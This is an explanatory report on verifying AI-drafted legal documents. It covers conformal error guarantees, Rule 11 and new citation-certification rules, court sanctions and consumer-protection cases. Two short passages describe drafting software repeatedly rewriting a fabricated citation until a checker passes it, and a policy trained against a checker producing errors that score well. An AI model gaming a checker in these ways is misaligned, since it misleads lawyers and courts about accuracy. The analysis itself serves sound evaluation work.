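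In the Mata example, the filter removes the only sentence that answers the client's question. Deleting claims can also make the remaining text misleading. A memo might state a general rule and then an exception that decides the case. If the exception scores lower because fewer sources discuss it, the filter would delete it and leave text that correctly states the general rule but leads to the wrong result.

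A firm could instead withhold the whole draft whenever the checker finds it doubtful. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share that any such method must withhold. Let μ be the share of drafts that contain an error and α the share the firm will accept among those it releases. If it withholds a share w, the errors can't exceed α(1 − w) among released drafts and w among withheld ones. So μ ≤ α(1 − w) + w, which gives

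w ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 30% of drafts contain an error and the firm accepts errors in 5% of the drafts it releases, it must withhold at least 26% of all drafts. If errors were independent, about 74% of documents with 20 citations would contain at least one fabricated citation at GPT-5.1's rate, and the firm would have to withhold at least 73% of all such documents to meet the same limit. A better checker can bring the firm closer to this minimum, but lowering the minimum requires a better drafting model.

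### New courts and new drafts

The proof depends on the new draft being of the same kind as the labelled ones. Even then, the guarantee is only an average across all drafts. If 80% of a firm's drafts concern contracts and 20% concern bankruptcy, the firm can meet a 90% target when 97.5% of its contract drafts are free of errors but only 60% of its bankruptcy drafts are.

In a new jurisdiction, the guarantee no longer applies. The database may contain less material there, the courts may use familiar terms differently, and false claims may score higher. No study here has tested this with law, but Kotte ran a similar test on general tasks such as answering questions and finding names in text, applying a threshold set on one dataset to another. In 14 of the 16 trials where the model's error rate on the second dataset exceeded the target, the error rate among the released answers did too.

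Kotte also tested a monitor that received the true result for every answer, including those it withheld. It correctly certified none of the 16 trials. Using such a monitor for legal work would require a lawyer to check every draft, which is the work the checker was supposed to save.

Changing the model that writes the drafts can have the same effect. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to text written by a small Qwen model. Accuracy could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. A law firm whose supplier updates the drafting model would therefore need new labelled drafts, even if the checker stays the same.

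The type of error in the labelled drafts matters too. Goo and colleagues use the same mathematics to guarantee that a checker will flag a chosen share of unsupported citations, such as 95%. They found that the guarantee holds for new text only if the errors there are about as hard to detect as the labelled ones. If a developer sets the threshold using citations to unrelated cases, which checkers catch easily, the guarantee may not hold for citations that name the right case but slightly misstate its rule.

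Training a policy against the checker would change the errors in this way, because the remaining false claims would be those that score well. The closest experiment is another by Chen and colleagues, who replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with false ones designed to look like the model's own mistakes. As the share of these false claims grew, accuracy dropped sharply below the target. Adding enough of them to the labelled examples brought accuracy back to the target but left many more answers empty.

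Even without any training, software can get a false citation past a checker by rewriting the paragraph until it passes. Suppose a checker catches 95% of unsupported citations, and a lawyer asks for authority that doesn't exist. If the software rewrites the paragraph after each rejection, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, a false citation will get through within sixteen attempts 56% of the time. The developer could set a new threshold using only paragraphs produced by this process, but lawyers would have to label them, and label a new set whenever the drafting model changed.

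## Who must vouch for the accuracy of a legal document?

Courts have long relied on the signature of the lawyer or litigant who files a document to certify it. The signature makes the signer answerable for the contents, and a court can punish a signer who fails to check them. It does not give an error rate, as a statistical guarantee would.

In US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what the signature means. Judge Castel fined the lawyers in *Mata* under this rule.

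### Rule 11, one element at a time

A lawyer must sign every filing in their own name, or the party must sign if they have no lawyer. According to Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, most pleadings don't also need a sworn statement, so the court relies heavily on the signature. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without considering what the signature means. A model can't sign, so the lawyer or party must still sign even if a reward model gives the filing a high score.

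Anyone who signs or files a document, or later argues from it, certifies it to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances. A lawyer who learns that *Varghese* is invented and still relies on it in court therefore breaches the rule again.

Honest belief isn't enough without a reasonable inquiry. The Supreme Court applied an objective standard in *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), under an earlier version of the rule. Business Guides published directories and planted false entries in them to catch copyists. It accused a competitor of copying ten of these entries, but a court clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten contained no false information. The Court upheld sanctions against Business Guides.

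Looking up a cited case takes little time. A reward model's score can't replace that check, though it could help a lawyer decide which draft to work on. Under the 1983 notes to Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, courts judging whether a lawyer checked enough before signing may consider how little time the lawyer had, or whether the lawyer depended on a client for facts or on another lawyer. But in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the signer can't leave the final judgement to a partner or subordinate, so it would be odd if the signer could leave it to software.

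After this inquiry, the signer certifies four things. Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a law firm's summary, includes the first two.

The first is that the filing has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay. This depends on the filer's motives, and a score for the text provides almost no information about them.

The signer also certifies that existing law, or a reasonable argument for changing it, supports the legal contentions. A reward model could help pick the stronger of two arguments, but it couldn't establish that the stronger one meets this standard. The standard is lenient, so a signature doesn't certify that the law is as the brief describes it. Even with no case on point, Mata's lawyers could have argued that the bankruptcy stay suspended the time limit, provided they had a serious argument.

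The signer must have evidence for each factual contention or identify it as one that further investigation will likely support. The claim that a serving cart injured Mata's knee needs testimony or medical records. A reward model without access to that evidence can assess only whether the claim sounds plausible.

Finally, denials of fact must rest on the evidence or, if the signer says so, on a reasonable belief or a lack of information. Before denying that the cart hit anyone, Avianca's lawyers would need to ask the crew.

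### Rules written for invented citations

Rule 11 covers legal contentions but doesn't mention individual citations. This may leave a gap, because an argument can be sound even if one of the cases cited for it is invented. Judge Barksdale (*Rules Suggestion*, May 2026) asked the federal rules committee to consider an extra certification, partly to forestall standing orders from judges who see a gap in the rule. Rodriguez (*Harboring No Hallucinations*, 2026) questions how well Rule 11 deters lawyers from filing AI-generated errors. One weakness is that a lawyer who receives an opponent's motion for sanctions can avoid it by withdrawing the filing within 21 days, although the judge can still act without a motion.

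Barksdale's model is a rule that the Florida Supreme Court adopted on its own initiative. By signing, a filer represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". According to the National Law Review, the rule also applies to people without a lawyer.

The table compares four versions of this idea.

| Courts | What the filer vouches for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | In force since 15 June 2026 |
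| Texas state courts | The filing is accurate, and its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed on 26 June 2026; no final approval by 22 September |
| Tenth Circuit (federal appeals) | A human has verified the authorities and quotations | Applies from the start of 2027 |
| Federal trial courts | An addition to Rule 11 similar to Florida's rule | Suggested on 29 May 2026; on the committee's October agenda |

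The wording matters most in Texas, where the state Supreme Court's *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would have signers state that a filing isn't groundless "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but state without that qualification that they "verified its accuracy". Under a literal reading, a lawyer who checked every citation carefully and missed one wrong page number would have made a false representation. The proposal softens this by having judges presume good faith and keep sanctions proportionate. The court expected the amendments to take effect on 1 October, but its list of 2026 orders showed no final approval by 22 September.

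The Texas proposal also tries to separate false citations from ordinary legal disagreement. An official comment says the rule isn't meant to cover disputes about the interpretation, application or persuasive force of real authorities. Citing *Rimstat* for a rule about bankruptcy stays would probably count as fabricating a holding, because the case doesn't discuss them, but a strained reading of a case that does discuss them probably wouldn't. The rule therefore covers the errors that are easiest to prove and leaves many of the harder ones to the opposing lawyer.

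Under the Tenth Circuit's rule, filers cannot rely on software alone. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that if the rule is violated, the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, or dismiss the appeal. A federal judge in Colorado has a similar requirement. Under the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, everyone who helped draft a filing must certify that the filer "or another human" checked any AI-written language for accuracy.

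None of these rules sets an error rate for the human. Liu and colleagues found mistakes in briefs from before ChatGPT, so human review doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A good automated checker might catch some errors that a tired lawyer would miss. But a court can question the lawyer about what they read and fine them if they read nothing, which gives them a reason to check the document.

### What judges treat as a failure to verify

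A lawyer can fail to verify a real case as well as an invented one. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 decision of the California Court of Appeal, most of the cited cases existed, but nearly all the quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. Many of the real cases didn't discuss the subject for which the lawyer cited them. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 and said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source.

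Appellate courts have continued to punish such errors in 2026. Demir cites *Noland* and *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a March 2026 Sixth Circuit decision, as examples of courts responding to unverified citations with fees, fines and bar referrals. The October case involving a Westlaw AI tool, *Mercante v. Tarzia*, raises the same problem, because under the *Noland* standard the software's reputation doesn't matter if nobody has read the cases.

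Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The judge found that three filings relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings.

Receiving a document late doesn't remove the duty either, though it can affect the penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over authorities invented by AI. Two received $3,000 sanctions. The third, the local lawyer, was not fined. He had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors.

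Courts don't object to automation as such. *In re Patrick Hughey* (Blacklock, 2026) concerned a deposition transcript that the company Skribe made from a video, with speech-to-text software and help from a human transcriber who wasn't a certified court reporter. The trial judge struck out the transcript because of how it was made. The Texas Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, because state law allows any reliable method of transcribing this type of deposition.

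The court left it to the other side to show that Skribe's method or transcript was unreliable, and didn't itself decide whether the method was reliable. It also warned that lawyers who knowingly or recklessly use a materially wrong transcript face severe sanctions. This works because anyone can compare a transcript with the video. A lawyer can similarly compare a citation with the decision it cites, but there is no comparable record for checking a preference score.

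### Memos, contracts and professional duties

Rule 11 doesn't apply to a contract or a client memo, because nobody files them in court. Lawyers still have professional duties of competence and honesty. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory, explains how these duties apply to generative AI. It warns that lawyers who rely on a tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification may breach their duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task.

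The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer may not have to read them all if they have already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves and found the summaries accurate. The opinion is stricter about court filings, where lawyers must review the output, including its citations and analysis, and correct any errors before they submit it.

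Testing a sample comes much closer to certifying accuracy than consulting a preference score does, but the sample has to be large. If a lawyer checks 60 contract summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, so around 50 of 1,000 summaries might be wrong. To lower that limit to 1%, the lawyer would need to check about 300 summaries and find no errors. The contracts in the sample would also need to resemble the rest.

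California may adopt a broader duty. The first version of its proposals, quoted in LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), would require lawyers to independently review and verify any AI output they use in representing a client, which would include memos and contracts. Another proposed comment, quoted in Pfefferkorn's *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes* (2026), covers the accuracy and existence of authorities cited to a court. According to Indisputably's *California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations*, the comments only explain existing duties.

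These proposals are not yet in force. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reports that a State Bar committee approved revisions in June, and a second comment period ended in August. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists the proposals as open for comment again until 12 January 2027.

English courts have reached a similar position without a new rule. In June 2025, the High Court decided *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. The documents in *Al-Haroun* cited 45 authorities, 18 of which didn't exist. Many of the real ones didn't contain the passages quoted from them or didn't support the point they were cited for. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it.

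The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even when someone else did the research. It referred the solicitor to his regulator.

### What a company may claim about accuracy

Companies that sell legal software don't sign the briefs, but consumer protection law restricts what they can say about their products. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and hadn't hired lawyers to assess the quality of its output. The final order, from early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and barred it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

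A preference study could be part of that evidence, because the claim compares software with lawyers. But the law professors' preferences in the study by Nyarko and colleagues, for example, wouldn't support a claim that the same model can draft a demand letter or a brief as well as a lawyer.

A stated error rate needs another kind of evidence. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty.

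The settlement doesn't set a maximum error rate. If Pieces advertises an error rate, it must either explain what the rate means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. Either way, the company must define "severe hallucination" before it can count them.

To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe hallucination, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At two minutes per summary, this would take 10,000 hours. The result would be too optimistic if the reviewers missed some errors.

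A win rate can't replace checking legal drafts against the law, even if it comes from 300,000 comparisons. A company whose drafts won 97% of those comparisons could truthfully advertise that figure as a measure of preference, if it said who compared what. To advertise the drafts as accurate, it would need people to check them and count the errors.
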